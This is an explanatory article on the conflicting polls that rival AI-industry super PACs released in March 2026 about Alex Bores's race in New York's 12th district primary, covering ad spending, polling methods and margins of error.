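# The rival AI super PAC polls of New York's 12th district primary, March 2026

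## The primary, the two AI networks and the polls they released

In March 2026, two rival political networks, both with money from the artificial intelligence industry, released conflicting polls of the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. The networks were fighting over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who helped write the state's AI safety law. Public First, which favors stronger safeguards on AI, was spending to elect him, and the poll it released put him narrowly first. Leading the Future, which wants national rules for AI in place of state ones, was spending to defeat him, and its poll put him third.

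Both networks gave their numbers to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, published around March 10, reported them together. It also cited a third poll, from the campaign of George Conway, one of Bores's opponents.

| Candidate | Poll shared by Public First | Leading the Future's poll | Conway campaign's poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% | 11% |
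| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% | 11% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | 25% |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% | 16% |

By then Leading the Future's network had spent $1.95 million on ads attacking Bores, and the rival network had spent $602,208 supporting him, about $2.55 million in all. Brad Carson, a former congressman who co-founded Public First, took the poll as proof that the attacks had failed, telling Transformer that Leading the Future had spent nearly $2 million to smear Bores and "the result is that he's leading the primary". Leading the Future's own poll put Bores at 11%, 12 points behind Schlossberg, and the group claimed that its ads were making a difference. Transformer's reporters thought it was unclear whether the money was having any effect.

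The Conway poll is closer to Leading the Future's, at least on Bores and Schlossberg, but it also came from someone with a stake in the race. Its interviewers told respondents nothing about the candidates beforehand, so the answers probably measured mainly name recognition, according to City & State's *Poll* (2026). A third of the respondents were undecided. Prediction markets had Lasher well ahead at the time, although he led none of the three polls. Lasher won the primary that June, with Bores second.

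### The race

The seat was open because Jerrold Nadler, first elected to the House of Representatives in 1992, was retiring. Nadler had beaten his Republican opponent 80% to 19% in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Micah Lasher (D), Jack Schlossberg (D)* (2026), so the winner of the Democratic primary on June 23 could expect to go to Congress.

New York's primaries are closed, so only voters registered with a party may vote in its primary. The candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. New York City voters rank candidates in primaries for mayor and other city offices, but not for Congress. With ten Democrats still running in early March, a candidate could win with well under half the vote, and a few points could separate first place from third.

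Four of the ten led in polling, fundraising and press attention:

- Alex Bores had represented part of the Upper East Side in the Assembly since 2023. Before that he worked as a software engineer and manager, including at the data company Palantir. He had raised more than $2.2 million by the end of 2025, the most of any candidate at that point.
- Micah Lasher, elected to the Assembly in 2024, had worked for Nadler, for Mayor Michael Bloomberg and for Governor Kathy Hochul. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, 2026.
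- Jack Schlossberg, a writer with a large following on social media, is a grandson of President John F. Kennedy.
- George Conway, a lawyer, co-founded the Lincoln Project, a group opposed to Donald Trump. He entered the race only in January 2026.

### The RAISE Act

Bores became a target because of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which he introduced in the Assembly in March 2025 and which Hochul signed that December. The version she and the legislature agreed on covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest AI models. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature had originally passed a much tougher bill, which barred companies from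 releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, compared with $3 million in the agreed version.

The industry said it objected to states making such rules at all. An early ad against Bores warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). But Leading the Future kept attacking him after accepting the softened law, and called his views extreme, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). Bores and his allies thought the attacks were meant to deter others. He warned that the spending would scare other legislators away from regulating AI, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor who later pledged about $3.5 million to help him, accused OpenAI of threatening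 to "make examples" of such candidates.

Lasher's record gives this explanation some support. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but the industry did not go after him in the same way, as WYSU (2026) noted after the vote. Defeating Bores was therefore never likely to put an opponent of the law in the seat. Carson told the Associated Press shortly before the primary that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that Public First would win either way. But Bores had led the work on the law and, unlike Lasher, had made AI regulation the center of his campaign. A group that disliked the law would have had reason to single him out even if it had no intention of frightening anyone else.

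### The two networks and their money

Both networks work mainly through super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, but may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its spending with a campaign, as SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explained. Money it spends to openly support or oppose a candidate, without the candidate's involvement, is called an independent expenditure. Super PACs report these expenditures and their donors' names to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign money in federal elections. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may do some political work and does not have to name its donors. It may give money to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit as the donor, so the people who funded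 the nonprofit stay anonymous.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI search company Perplexity. The filings covered in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) list $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the firm's founders. The network entered 2026 with $49.6 million in hand. OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms, and the Brockmans give in a personal capacity. Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races and ran the ads against Bores, and to American Mission, which works in Republican races. The network is modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC through which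 the cryptocurrency industry helped elect friendly candidates and unseat a hostile senator in 2024.

Leading the Future says it supports regulation, provided that it comes from Congress. In a statement to NOTUS for *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026), Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, described the goal as "a national regulatory framework" that would create jobs, help the United States win the race against China and include strong guardrails for children and other users. According to the launch announcement, preserved in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the network would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the people who support them, and would begin in four states, including New York.

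Public First doubts that Leading the Future wants a federal standard and accuses it of fighting regulation in private. The disagreement is largely about timing. Congress could make a national law replacing state laws as strict as it chose, but it had passed no such law by the time of the primary and showed little sign of doing so. Blocking state laws in the meantime would have left the companies with hardly any AI rules to follow.

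Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, founded Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, to counter Leading the Future. The network's central organization, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) that shared the poll with Transformer. It funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats and backed Bores; Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans; and Public First PAC, which supports both. The network presents itself as the voice of a public that wants safeguards on AI. According to its largest known donor (Anthropic, 2026), its priorities include transparency from the companies that build the most powerful models, controls on the export of AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons. The network also wants a federal framework for AI, but opposes overriding state laws unless Congress enacts something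 stronger.

That donor, the AI company Anthropic, gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, a few weeks before the poll. Bores's opponents emphasized the gift, and Schlossberg told him in a debate that he was caught in a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The company's money is less closely linked to the ads than that suggests, because Anthropic gave it on the condition that it not go toward influencing elections. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, at least $5.5 million that Public First Action had passed to its super PACs by the spring must therefore have come from other donors, most of whom are anonymous. Still, $20 million for policy work can free up other funds for campaigning. Carson told the Associated Press that the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything.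 By the end of June the total had passed $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), which would make Anthropic's share at that date a quarter or slightly less.

The network that campaigns for transparency disclosed less than Leading the Future, whose super PACs name their donors, although its nonprofit, Build American AI, does not.

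### Likely voters and the margin of error

Polling a primary is harder than polling a general election, mostly because far fewer people vote and nobody knows in advance who they will be. To find likely voters, pollsters can start from the voter file, the official list of registered voters, which in New York shows each person's party and which past elections they voted in, but not whom they voted for. Pollsters can also ask people whether they vote in primaries and end the interview with those who do not. Afterwards they usually weight the answers. If people under 45 make up 20% of the interviews but the pollster expects them to cast 30% of the votes, each of their answers is counted 1.5 times.

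Conway's pollster, GQR, drew its sample from the voter file and weighted it to match the region and demographics of the people it expected to vote, according to its *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026). The poll that Public First shared asked about primary voting, and all 608 people in the published results said they usually vote in Democratic primaries. Both approaches depend on a guess about who will turn out, and competent firms can guess differently.

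Chance adds a further error, because a pollster interviews a few hundred people out of many thousands. The margin of error measures its usual size. At the conventional 95% level of confidence the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of interviews and p is the share of respondents who gave a certain answer. Pollsters normally quote the margin for p = 0.5, where it is widest. With 300 interviews it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 300), or about 5.7 percentage points. If a pollster could repeat such a poll many times with fresh random samples, about 95 in 100 of the results would fall within 5.7 points of the true figure. For GQR's 500 interviews the formula gives 4.38 points, exactly the margin in the firm's memo. Precision is expensive, since halving the margin takes four times as many interviews.

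The formula assumes a simple random sample. Weighting usually makes the real margin somewhat larger, and no margin of error accounts for a wrong guess about turnout, a leading question, or differences between people who answer polls and people who don't.

The margin of error on a lead is wider than the margin on either candidate's share, because a respondent who switches from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two votes. For shares p₁ and p₂ in the same poll, the margin on the lead is 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n). In the poll behind Carson's claim, Bores had 20% and Lasher 19% among 608 respondents, which gives a lead of 1 point with a margin of about 5. Bores's 2-point lead over Schlossberg was also within its margin. Only his 7-point lead over Conway was larger than chance would usually explain.

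## What the $2.55 million bought

Leading the Future's Think Big spent about $1.95 million, just over three-quarters of the $2.55 million, attacking Bores between December 10, 2025, and March 2, 2026. The remaining $602,208 supported Bores, and most of it came from Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC.

Super PACs must report large independent expenditures to the FEC within a day or two, so anyone can track the spending almost purchase by purchase. The table below combines the dates and amounts in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* with the medium Think Big listed in its filings.

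| Date | Think Big, against Bores | What Think Big bought | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 10 | $118,350 | Digital ads | |
| January 23 | $326,003 | Cable television, digital and print ads | |
| January 29–30 | $266,420 | Digital ads ($124,772), mail ($81,648), texts ($60,000) | |
| February 4–6 | $427,253 | Cable television ($231,969), digital ads ($113,661), mail ($81,623) | |
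| February 13 | $279,240 | Mail ($154,518), digital ads ($124,722) | |
| February 17 | | | $137,760 |
| February 20 | $214,888 | Digital ads ($116,136), cable television ($98,752) | |
| February 23 | | | $141,525 |
| February 27 | | | $188,700 |
| March 2 | $317,272 | Digital ads ($206,136), print ads ($111,136) | |
| Total | $1,949,426 | | $467,985 |

Think Big spent the most on digital ads, at least $804,000. It also spent at least $331,000 on cable television, about $318,000 on mail, at least $111,000 on print and $60,000 on texts. The true figures for digital, cable and print are higher, because these leave out a January 23 purchase that Think Big reported as a single sum covering all three.

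The total may count one mailing twice. Trackers list mailings of $81,623 on both February 4 and February 13, but the running total for 2026 in Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on February 14, is only large enough to include one of them. Think Big may have reported the other separately. Two mailings at the same price would not be unusual, since the log of filings in *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) shows that Think Big bought more at about $82,000 each in April and May. If the second mailing is a duplicate, the attacks cost about $1.87 million.

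The makers of the ads are harder to identify. Think Big paid for all of the ads through one company, Lantern Production Consultants. According to the *Complaint* (2026) that the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center filed with the FEC in May, Lantern registered in Delaware two weeks after Think Big registered with the FEC. Lantern has no website, its address is a rented mailbox in Nevada, and no other federal committee had reported paying it. The group argues that Lantern exists to hide the firms that did the work.

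A super PAC does not normally have to list its contractors' subcontractors. But the FEC based that rule on a case in which the contractor was independent of the committee and expected to have other clients, and Lantern seems to meet neither condition. The complaint could still fail. In 2022 three FEC commissioners defended their votes to dismiss a similar one, partly by arguing that a committee must name subcontractors only when the contractor merely passes money along. Lantern's work for Think Big also included polling, so the filings do not show who conducted the group's polls either.

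### The attacks on Bores

In The Nation, Bores (2026) recalled learning in a call on November 16, 2025 that Leading the Future had made him its main target and would spend "millions" against him. He wrote that the group put the figure at $10 million or more three weeks later. By early March it had spent about a fifth of that.

The December ad was Think Big's only independent expenditure of 2025, according to the FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2026). It was probably the ad that warned of a "chaotic patchwork" of state AI rules, since that ad ran early and the next one had a different subject. If so, the network first attacked Bores over AI, then dropped the issue within weeks.

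The second ad, which Think Big bought on January 23 for television and digital platforms, was about Bores's former employer, Palantir. Palantir has a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reported that the ad claimed Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations".

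That charge is about as damaging as any in a Manhattan Democratic primary. Federal agents had recently killed two people in Minneapolis, and Lasher traveled there that weekend to join protests against ICE. Bores and most of his opponents had called for abolishing the agency.

His campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter the same weekend, calling the ad's statements "false and defamatory". It also wrote to the television stations running the ad and accused Think Big of buying the airtime too late on a Friday for stations to pull the ad before Monday. Campaign consultants told City & State that such letters are fairly common, though not every negative ad prompts one.

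In his defense, Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract. He said he had worked on a Justice Department contract and had declined to include immigration work in it. His name is on a 2018 patent for a database system, but his campaign said Palantir used that software to help the department read big banks' loan records, and never for ICE. Bores also said he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE, and told KEYT, a California television station, in a statement that leaving had cost him "millions of dollars".

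Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto did not withdraw the claim. He accused Bores of hypocrisy and demanded that he disclose how long he had worked at Palantir, which products he had worked on, how much he had earned, and whether the company had used those products in its work for ICE. The last demand seems inconsistent with the ad, which had already answered that question.

City & State had established that Bores was at Palantir while the company held the ICE contract. It also noted that the controversy over the contract began well before he left, which weakens his account of why he resigned. But neither fact shows that he built or sold anything for ICE, and Vlasto offered no evidence that he had. Based on what both sides made public, the ad claimed more than Think Big could support.

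The attack was also odd coming from this network, because Joe Lonsdale, one of its early backers, co-founded Palantir. When City & State asked about him, Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the network's Republican arm, and not to Think Big. The filings support this. They show that a company Lonsdale appears to control gave $250,000 to American Mission. But Leading the Future supplies nearly all the money for both arms, so the separation doesn't mean much.

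*Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the network opposes Bores over AI safety but leaves the issue out of its ads because its own position is so unpopular. This is a supporter's explanation, and it fits the Palantir ad well but not the "chaotic patchwork" ad. More than half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, according to a Pew survey that NOTUS cited, so it would have been hard to win voters over with an ad defending the industry. A group trying to beat a candidate has every reason to use whatever hurts him most, whether or not it relates to the group's own cause.

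If the ads did reduce Bores's support in February, they probably did so by linking him to ICE, so his lower poll numbers would be weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act.

### The money for Bores

The $602,208 spent supporting him is harder to account for than the money spent against him. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $467,985 of it in four purchases from February 17 to 27. That is consistent with the "nearly $470,000" that Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported from the committee's first-quarter filings.

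A second super PAC, Dream NYC, which is not part of the Public First network, had spent about $110,000 by February 13, mostly on television. Almost all of the $402,510 it had raised by the end of March came from Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, who gave $290,000, and Dylan Mavrides, a trader at Jane Street, who gave $100,000. Transformer classes Dream NYC with the Public First committees as "pro-safety", which is probably why the $602,208 includes its spending.

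That leaves about $24,500 unexplained. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* put Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending at $484,000 by March 5, about $16,000 more than the total of the PAC's dated purchases, so a late or amended filing may account for some of the $24,500.

The gap is small, but Dream NYC's share changes the comparison between the two networks. Across all groups, Bores's attackers outspent his outside supporters by a little more than three to one, while Think Big outspent Public First's own committee by more than four to one.

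The filings show that these ads supported Bores but don't describe their content. Transformer's tracker also doesn't list a medium for Jobs and Democracy PAC's February purchases, though the PAC's next purchases, in April, were for television and digital ads.

### The cost per vote

The primary drew 107,890 votes in June. The $2.55 million comes to about $24 per vote, with $18 spent attacking Bores and a little under $6 supporting him.

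That is a lot of money for one candidate in one primary, but the figure overstates how much advertising each voter saw. Some of the cable and digital ads will have reached people outside the district, and many people inside it are not registered Democrats or did not vote. Mail and texts waste less, because a campaign can use the voter file to send them only to people who usually vote in primaries. Think Big spent about a fifth of its money on mail and texts.

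In other respects $24 is too low, because it leaves out overhead and what the candidates spent themselves. By the spring, Think Big had reported another $1.7 million in operating expenses across all its races. The figure also excludes spending by Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs campaigns promoting the AI industry. The nonprofit doesn't report these as independent expenditures because they don't openly back or oppose a candidate.

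In the week of the vote, NOTUS put the networks' spending at roughly $8 million against Bores and $12 million for him. The March total of $2.55 million was about an eighth of what they eventually spent.

### What voters could have seen before the interviews

The polls' interviews took place between February 4 and March 2. Think Big kept buying ads throughout that period, and Jobs and Democracy PAC started nearly two weeks into it. Respondents interviewed later could therefore have seen much more of the $2.55 million in advertising than those interviewed earlier.

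The dates in the filings are a fairly good guide to when the ads appeared. On the FEC's form, committees report the date they spent or committed the money and the date the ad reached the public. In Think Big's report of February 14, these dates were never more than three days apart. But an ad purchase can pay for days or weeks of airtime, so the sums below are upper limits.

Before February 4, Think Big had spent $710,773 against Bores. It spent another $313,592 that day on cable ads and a mailing that were unlikely to have reached many people by the evening. Jobs and Democracy PAC had not yet spent anything. Someone interviewed at the very start of the period could therefore have been exposed to little more than a third of the attack spending and none of Jobs and Democracy PAC's ads for Bores.

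Someone interviewed on March 2 could have seen ads from up to $1.63 million of spending against Alex Bores and $467,985 for him, though 40% of Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending was dated only three days earlier. Think Big's last $317,272, about 16% of its total, is dated March 2 and came too late to affect more than a few of the interviews.

When Carson told Transformer that Bores was leading after nearly $2 million of attacks, he was therefore counting ads that the people in his poll could not yet have seen. Leading the Future credited its ads with Bores's 11%, but that claim also depends on when its poll was taken. A poll from early February would have reached voters after two months of attacks and almost no reply, while one from the end of the month would have reached them when both sides were running ads.

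## How each poll was made and what it found

Public Policy Polling, a North Carolina firm, conducted the poll that Public First shared. The firm surveyed 608 likely Democratic primary voters on February 26 and 27, 66% by text message and 34% by landline. According to the firm's *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026), 30% were not sure how they would vote, more than the 20% who put Bores first.

Some questions include instructions to press a number to answer, so the landline calls were probably recordings rather than live interviews. The firm made no cell phone calls, whereas GQR called both cell phones and landlines for Conway's campaign.

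### The questionnaire

The survey's first question was about President Trump's job performance, which 89% of respondents disapproved of. The second was whether they usually vote in Democratic primaries, Republican primaries or neither. Questions about Governor Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani followed, with 65% approving of Hochul and 56% approving of Mamdani.

Respondents then gave their opinion of Bores, Lasher, Conway and Schlossberg, one at a time, so they had heard or read all four names before the vote question. That may have affected their answers, since most people had no opinion of Bores or Lasher.

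For the vote question, Public Policy Polling told people that the candidates "include" these four and asked whom they would vote for if the primary were held that day. The published answers are the four names and "not sure", so anyone who preferred one of the other six Democrats still running had to pick a second choice or answer "not sure". Bores was listed first in both the opinion questions and the vote question, and the order was not alphabetical. Pollsters often shuffle the names because a name's place in a list can affect how many people choose it, but the published results don't show whether Public Policy Polling did.

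The poll then asked two questions about Bores alone, covering how much people had seen, heard or read about him lately and whether it had been positive or negative (56% said mostly negative). Because these questions came after the vote question, they could not have hurt Bores's result by reminding people of the attack ads. Nothing earlier in the questionnaire praised Bores or criticized his opponents, so the wording gives little reason to suspect that the poll steered people toward him.

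### The sample and its subgroups

The survey ended with questions about the respondents. The table gives each group's share of the sample and how its members would vote. It leaves out groups of about 50 people or fewer, whose results are too uncertain to be useful.

| Group | Share of sample | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
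| Women | 56% | 13% | 21% | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Men | 42% | 29% | 18% | 13% | 11% | 30% |
| Aged 18 to 45 | 30% | 31% | 22% | 11% | 9% | 28% |
| Aged 46 to 65 | 30% | 22% | 17% | 18% | 13% | 31% |
| Older than 65 | 40% | 10% | 19% | 23% | 16% | 31% |
| East Side | 48% | 30% | 8% | 17% | 17% | 28% |
| West Side | 48% | 11% | 30% | 19% | 9% | 31% |
| Voted for Mamdani in 2025 | 47% | 19% | 22% | 21% | 8% | 30% |
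| Voted for Andrew Cuomo in 2025 | 45% | 22% | 16% | 17% | 17% | 29% |
| Answered by text | 66% | 26% | 18% | 15% | 11% | 30% |
| Answered by landline | 34% | 7% | 21% | 23% | 18% | 31% |

In the sample, 80% had at least a four-year college degree and 67% were white. Homeowners and renters were almost equally common.

Bores led among men, people under 66, East Siders and people who answered by text. He came last of the four among women, people over 65 and people who answered by landline. He led Lasher 30% to 8% on the East Side and trailed him 11% to 30% on the West Side, as one would expect, since they represent opposite sides of Central Park in the Assembly. Bores's support varied little by how people had voted for mayor, but Conway did twice as well among Cuomo's voters as among Mamdani's.

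Subgroups are smaller than the full sample, so chance affects them more. The margin of error on the difference between two separate groups is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are a candidate's shares in the two groups and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in them. About 401 people answered by text and 207 by landline, which gives a margin of 5.5 points on Bores's 19-point difference between them. The differences between men and women, between the youngest and oldest voters, and between the East and West Sides are also more than twice their margins. Bores's 20% therefore depended heavily on the mix of people in the sample. With more landline interviews or more voters over 65, he would probably not have led.

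### Who paid for the Public Policy Polling survey

The published results do not identify a client. Transformer received the numbers from Public First Action and described them as Public First's polling. Local coverage credited Dream NYC, the super PAC that was also running ads for Bores. Briefly's *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress*, which summarizes a report by the local news site Patch, says Dream NYC published the poll on a Wednesday. This was probably March 11 or 18, because Transformer had the numbers as an exclusive around March 10. Patch reported 605 respondents, not 608, but the dates and the candidates' shares match, so it was almost certainly the same survey.

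Our Town's *Race for Congress* (2026) also credited the poll to the committee, which it called "Dreams NYC" and described as a group that had opposed Cuomo and Eric Adams in the race for mayor. The newspaper seems to have confused it with DREAM (2025), short for "Don't Rank Evil Andrew for Mayor", a super PAC that urged voters to leave Cuomo off their ballots. All of Dream NYC's ad spending has supported Bores.

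Dream NYC and the Public First network share a treasurer, Jorge Badillo, who signed both Dream NYC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) and Jobs and Democracy PAC's *Miscellaneous Electronic Submission to the FEC* (2026). The two committees also use the same mailbox in Washington. This is weak evidence that the same people control both, because many political committees hire a professional treasurer who handles paperwork for several clients from one address.

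By the end of September, Public First's organizations had supplied about $19.5 million of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised, according to Transformer's tracker. They had given Dream NYC nothing as of June 3. Individuals had contributed all of Dream NYC's roughly $1.2 million, including $790,000 from Daniel Ziegler, the Anthropic researcher who was its main donor before the poll. Another $200,000 came from a member of OpenAI's technical staff, even though OpenAI's president was helping to fund the campaign against Bores.

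Dream NYC's report for April 1 to June 3 lists no payment to Public Policy Polling, but Dream NYC could still have been the client. It would more likely have paid for a February poll in the first quarter, when it had about $57,000 in operating expenses, and it could also have paid through a consultant. Public First Action is a nonprofit and does not have to give the FEC a full list of the firms it pays, so there may be no public record if it bought the poll.

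The records therefore don't show who paid for the poll. Two legally separate groups had it and both released it, which the rules allow because super PACs may share research with other outside groups. Knowing who paid is not essential to judging the poll, because Dream NYC and Public First's network were both already paying for ads supporting Bores. Either way, the sponsor was a group on Bores's side with a stake in the race.

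### Leading the Future's two polls

Think Big's filings don't show who did its polling, but West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* (2026) identified Leading the Future's pollster as Schoen Cooperman Research. The firm polled the race twice in February, surveying 300 likely voters each time.

| Candidate | February 4–9 | February 22–25 |
|---|---|---|
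| Jack Schlossberg | 23% | 23% |
| George Conway | 16% | 13% |
| Alex Bores | 9% | 11% |
| Micah Lasher | 8% | 6% |

Very little changed between the two polls. Bores gained 2 points, or about six respondents, and the margin of error on that change is 4.8 points. Conway's 3-point drop and Lasher's 2-point drop are also well within their margins of error. If the attack ads modestly reduced Bores's support in those weeks, the polls were too small to detect it.

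Leading the Future gave the later poll to Transformer. In it, Schlossberg led Conway by 10 points. The margin of error on that lead was about 7 points, so he was probably ahead among the kind of voters the firm reached. The order below him was much less certain. Bores trailed Conway by 2 points, with a margin of error of more than 5 on that gap, so he could easily have been second.

Schoen Cooperman offered respondents more candidates than Public Policy Polling did, including several who had left the race by the middle of March. These were probably Matthew Shurka, a gay rights advocate who endorsed Bores, Alan Pardee, a financial executive, and Jami Boyd, a journalist. West Side Spirit reported that all three were dropping out around that time. The firm left out Cameron Kasky, a survivor of the 2018 Parkland school shooting, who had withdrawn on January 14. The candidates outside the top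 four received 11% between them, as much as Bores and almost twice as much as Lasher. Another 36% of respondents were unsure.

West Side Spirit's article gives February 24 as the last day of interviews, while the caption to the pollster's chart in the paper gives February 25.

### What the sponsors disclosed

The table compares the two late-February polls. The margins of error come from the standard formula, because neither sponsor's published figures include one.

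| | Public Policy Polling | Schoen Cooperman |
|---|---|---|
| Released by | Public First Action and Dream NYC | Leading the Future |
| Field dates | February 26–27 | February 22–25 |
| Likely voters interviewed | 608 | 300 |
| Margin of error | 4.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Interview method | 66% text, 34% landline | Not reported |
| Candidates offered | Four | The same four and several others |
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% |
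| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% |
| Other candidates | Not offered | 11% |
| Unsure | 30% | 36% |

At first the public learned very little about either poll. Transformer's article gave the shares of the four leading candidates but not the pollster, field dates or sample size. It also left out the share of undecided voters, so readers who saw Carson's claim that Bores was leading could not tell that 30% of respondents in his poll had not chosen a candidate.

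The pro-Bores side's poll is much better documented. Public Policy Polling's results include the full wording and order of the questions and breakdowns by eight characteristics, some of them unflattering to Bores, such as his 7% among landline respondents. But the results omit some important details, namely the client's name, where the firm got its phone numbers, and whether it weighted the answers. For example, people over 65 make up 40% of the sample, and a reader can't tell whether that reflects who responded or the share of the June vote that the firm expected them to cast.

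Leading the Future's poll is harder to check because the accounts in Transformer, West Side Spirit and Our Town do not give the interview method, the question wording, the weighting or any results by age, sex or neighborhood. There is no sign that Schoen Cooperman described the candidates to respondents before asking how they would vote, but this can't be ruled out without the questionnaire. Conway's campaign had a similar interest in a flattering result, but GQR described its interview method, the source of its sample and its approach to weighting in one short paragraph.

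Public Policy Polling did its interviews while GQR was still doing its own, starting the day after Schoen Cooperman finished. But its survey was released late, which misled at least one newspaper. On March 26, Our Town called it the latest poll and compared it with the other two as if it were more recent, reporting that Conway seemed to have faded and that slightly fewer voters were undecided.

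## Why the two polls disagreed

Public Policy Polling had Bores 9 points higher and Lasher 13 points higher than Schoen Cooperman did, although it started interviewing the day after Schoen Cooperman finished. The firms were much closer on the other two candidates. Both had Conway at 13%, and they differed by 5 points on Schlossberg.

The polls therefore disagreed about both state legislators, not just Bores. Bores and Lasher had a combined 39% in Public Policy Polling's survey and 17% in Schoen Cooperman's. Of the 22-point difference, 11 points went to minor candidates whom Public Policy Polling did not offer, 6 to unsure respondents, and 5 to Schlossberg in Schoen Cooperman's survey. Deliberate bias toward Bores is an unlikely explanation, because a pollster who wanted to favor him would have had no reason to boost Lasher, one of his main rivals, even more.

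### Chance

The margin of error on Bores's 1-point lead over Lasher was 5 points, so chance could easily have produced the lead. Even taken at face value, the poll made it only about twice as likely that Bores was ahead of Lasher as behind him, so Carson had little basis for saying that Bores was leading.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 9-point gap between the two polls in support for Bores. The standard error, which measures the usual size of a chance difference between the polls, is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 608 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 300) = 0.024, or 2.4 points, so the gap is about 3.7 standard errors. If two firms asked random samples of the same voters the same question, their results would differ by that much about once in 5,000 tries.

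| | Public Policy Polling | Schoen Cooperman | Gap in points | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bores | 20% | 11% | 9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Lasher | 19% | 6% | 13 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Bores and Lasher together | 39% | 17% | 22 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | 5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Conway | 13% | 13% | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Unsure | 30% | 36% | 6 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Chance could account for the differences on Schlossberg and the undecided voters, but not for those on Bores and Lasher.

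These figures assume that every interview counts equally. Weighting makes a poll less precise because some people's answers then count for more than others'. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted interviews that would be just as precise is

effective n = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

GQR weighted its poll for Conway's campaign but published the margin of error for an unweighted poll, so the real margin of error was probably wider. Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. If half of 608 respondents count once and the other half count twice, the effective sample size is 547, and more uneven weights reduce it further. Pollsters often leave this effect out of the margins of error they publish.

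Neither Public Policy Polling nor Schoen Cooperman published its weights. If weighting cut the effective size of both polls by a third, the standard errors would grow by 22%, and the gaps would be 3.0 standard errors for Bores and 5.1 for Lasher. For the Bores gap to fall within the 95% margin, the polls' effective sizes would have to be only about 170 and 84 interviews. For the Lasher gap, they would have to be about 61 and 30. Weighting that severe would be very unusual.

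The calculation also assumes that the sponsors would have released these polls whatever the results. If sponsors publish only the polls they like, chance can produce larger gaps between published polls than the formula suggests.

### The candidate list and undecided voters

The two polls listed different candidates, but they can be compared by counting only the respondents who chose one of the four candidates both firms offered. These respondents made up 70% of Public Policy Polling's sample and 53% of Schoen Cooperman's, so Bores's share becomes 20 / 70 = 29% in the first poll and 11 / 53 = 21% in the second. The table also includes the GQR poll, in which 63% chose one of the four.

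| Share of those choosing one of the four | Public Policy Polling | Schoen Cooperman | GQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bores | 29% | 21% | 17% |
| Lasher | 27% | 11% | 17% |
| Schlossberg | 26% | 43% | 40% |
| Conway | 19% | 25% | 25% |
| Bores and Lasher together | 56% | 32% | 35% |

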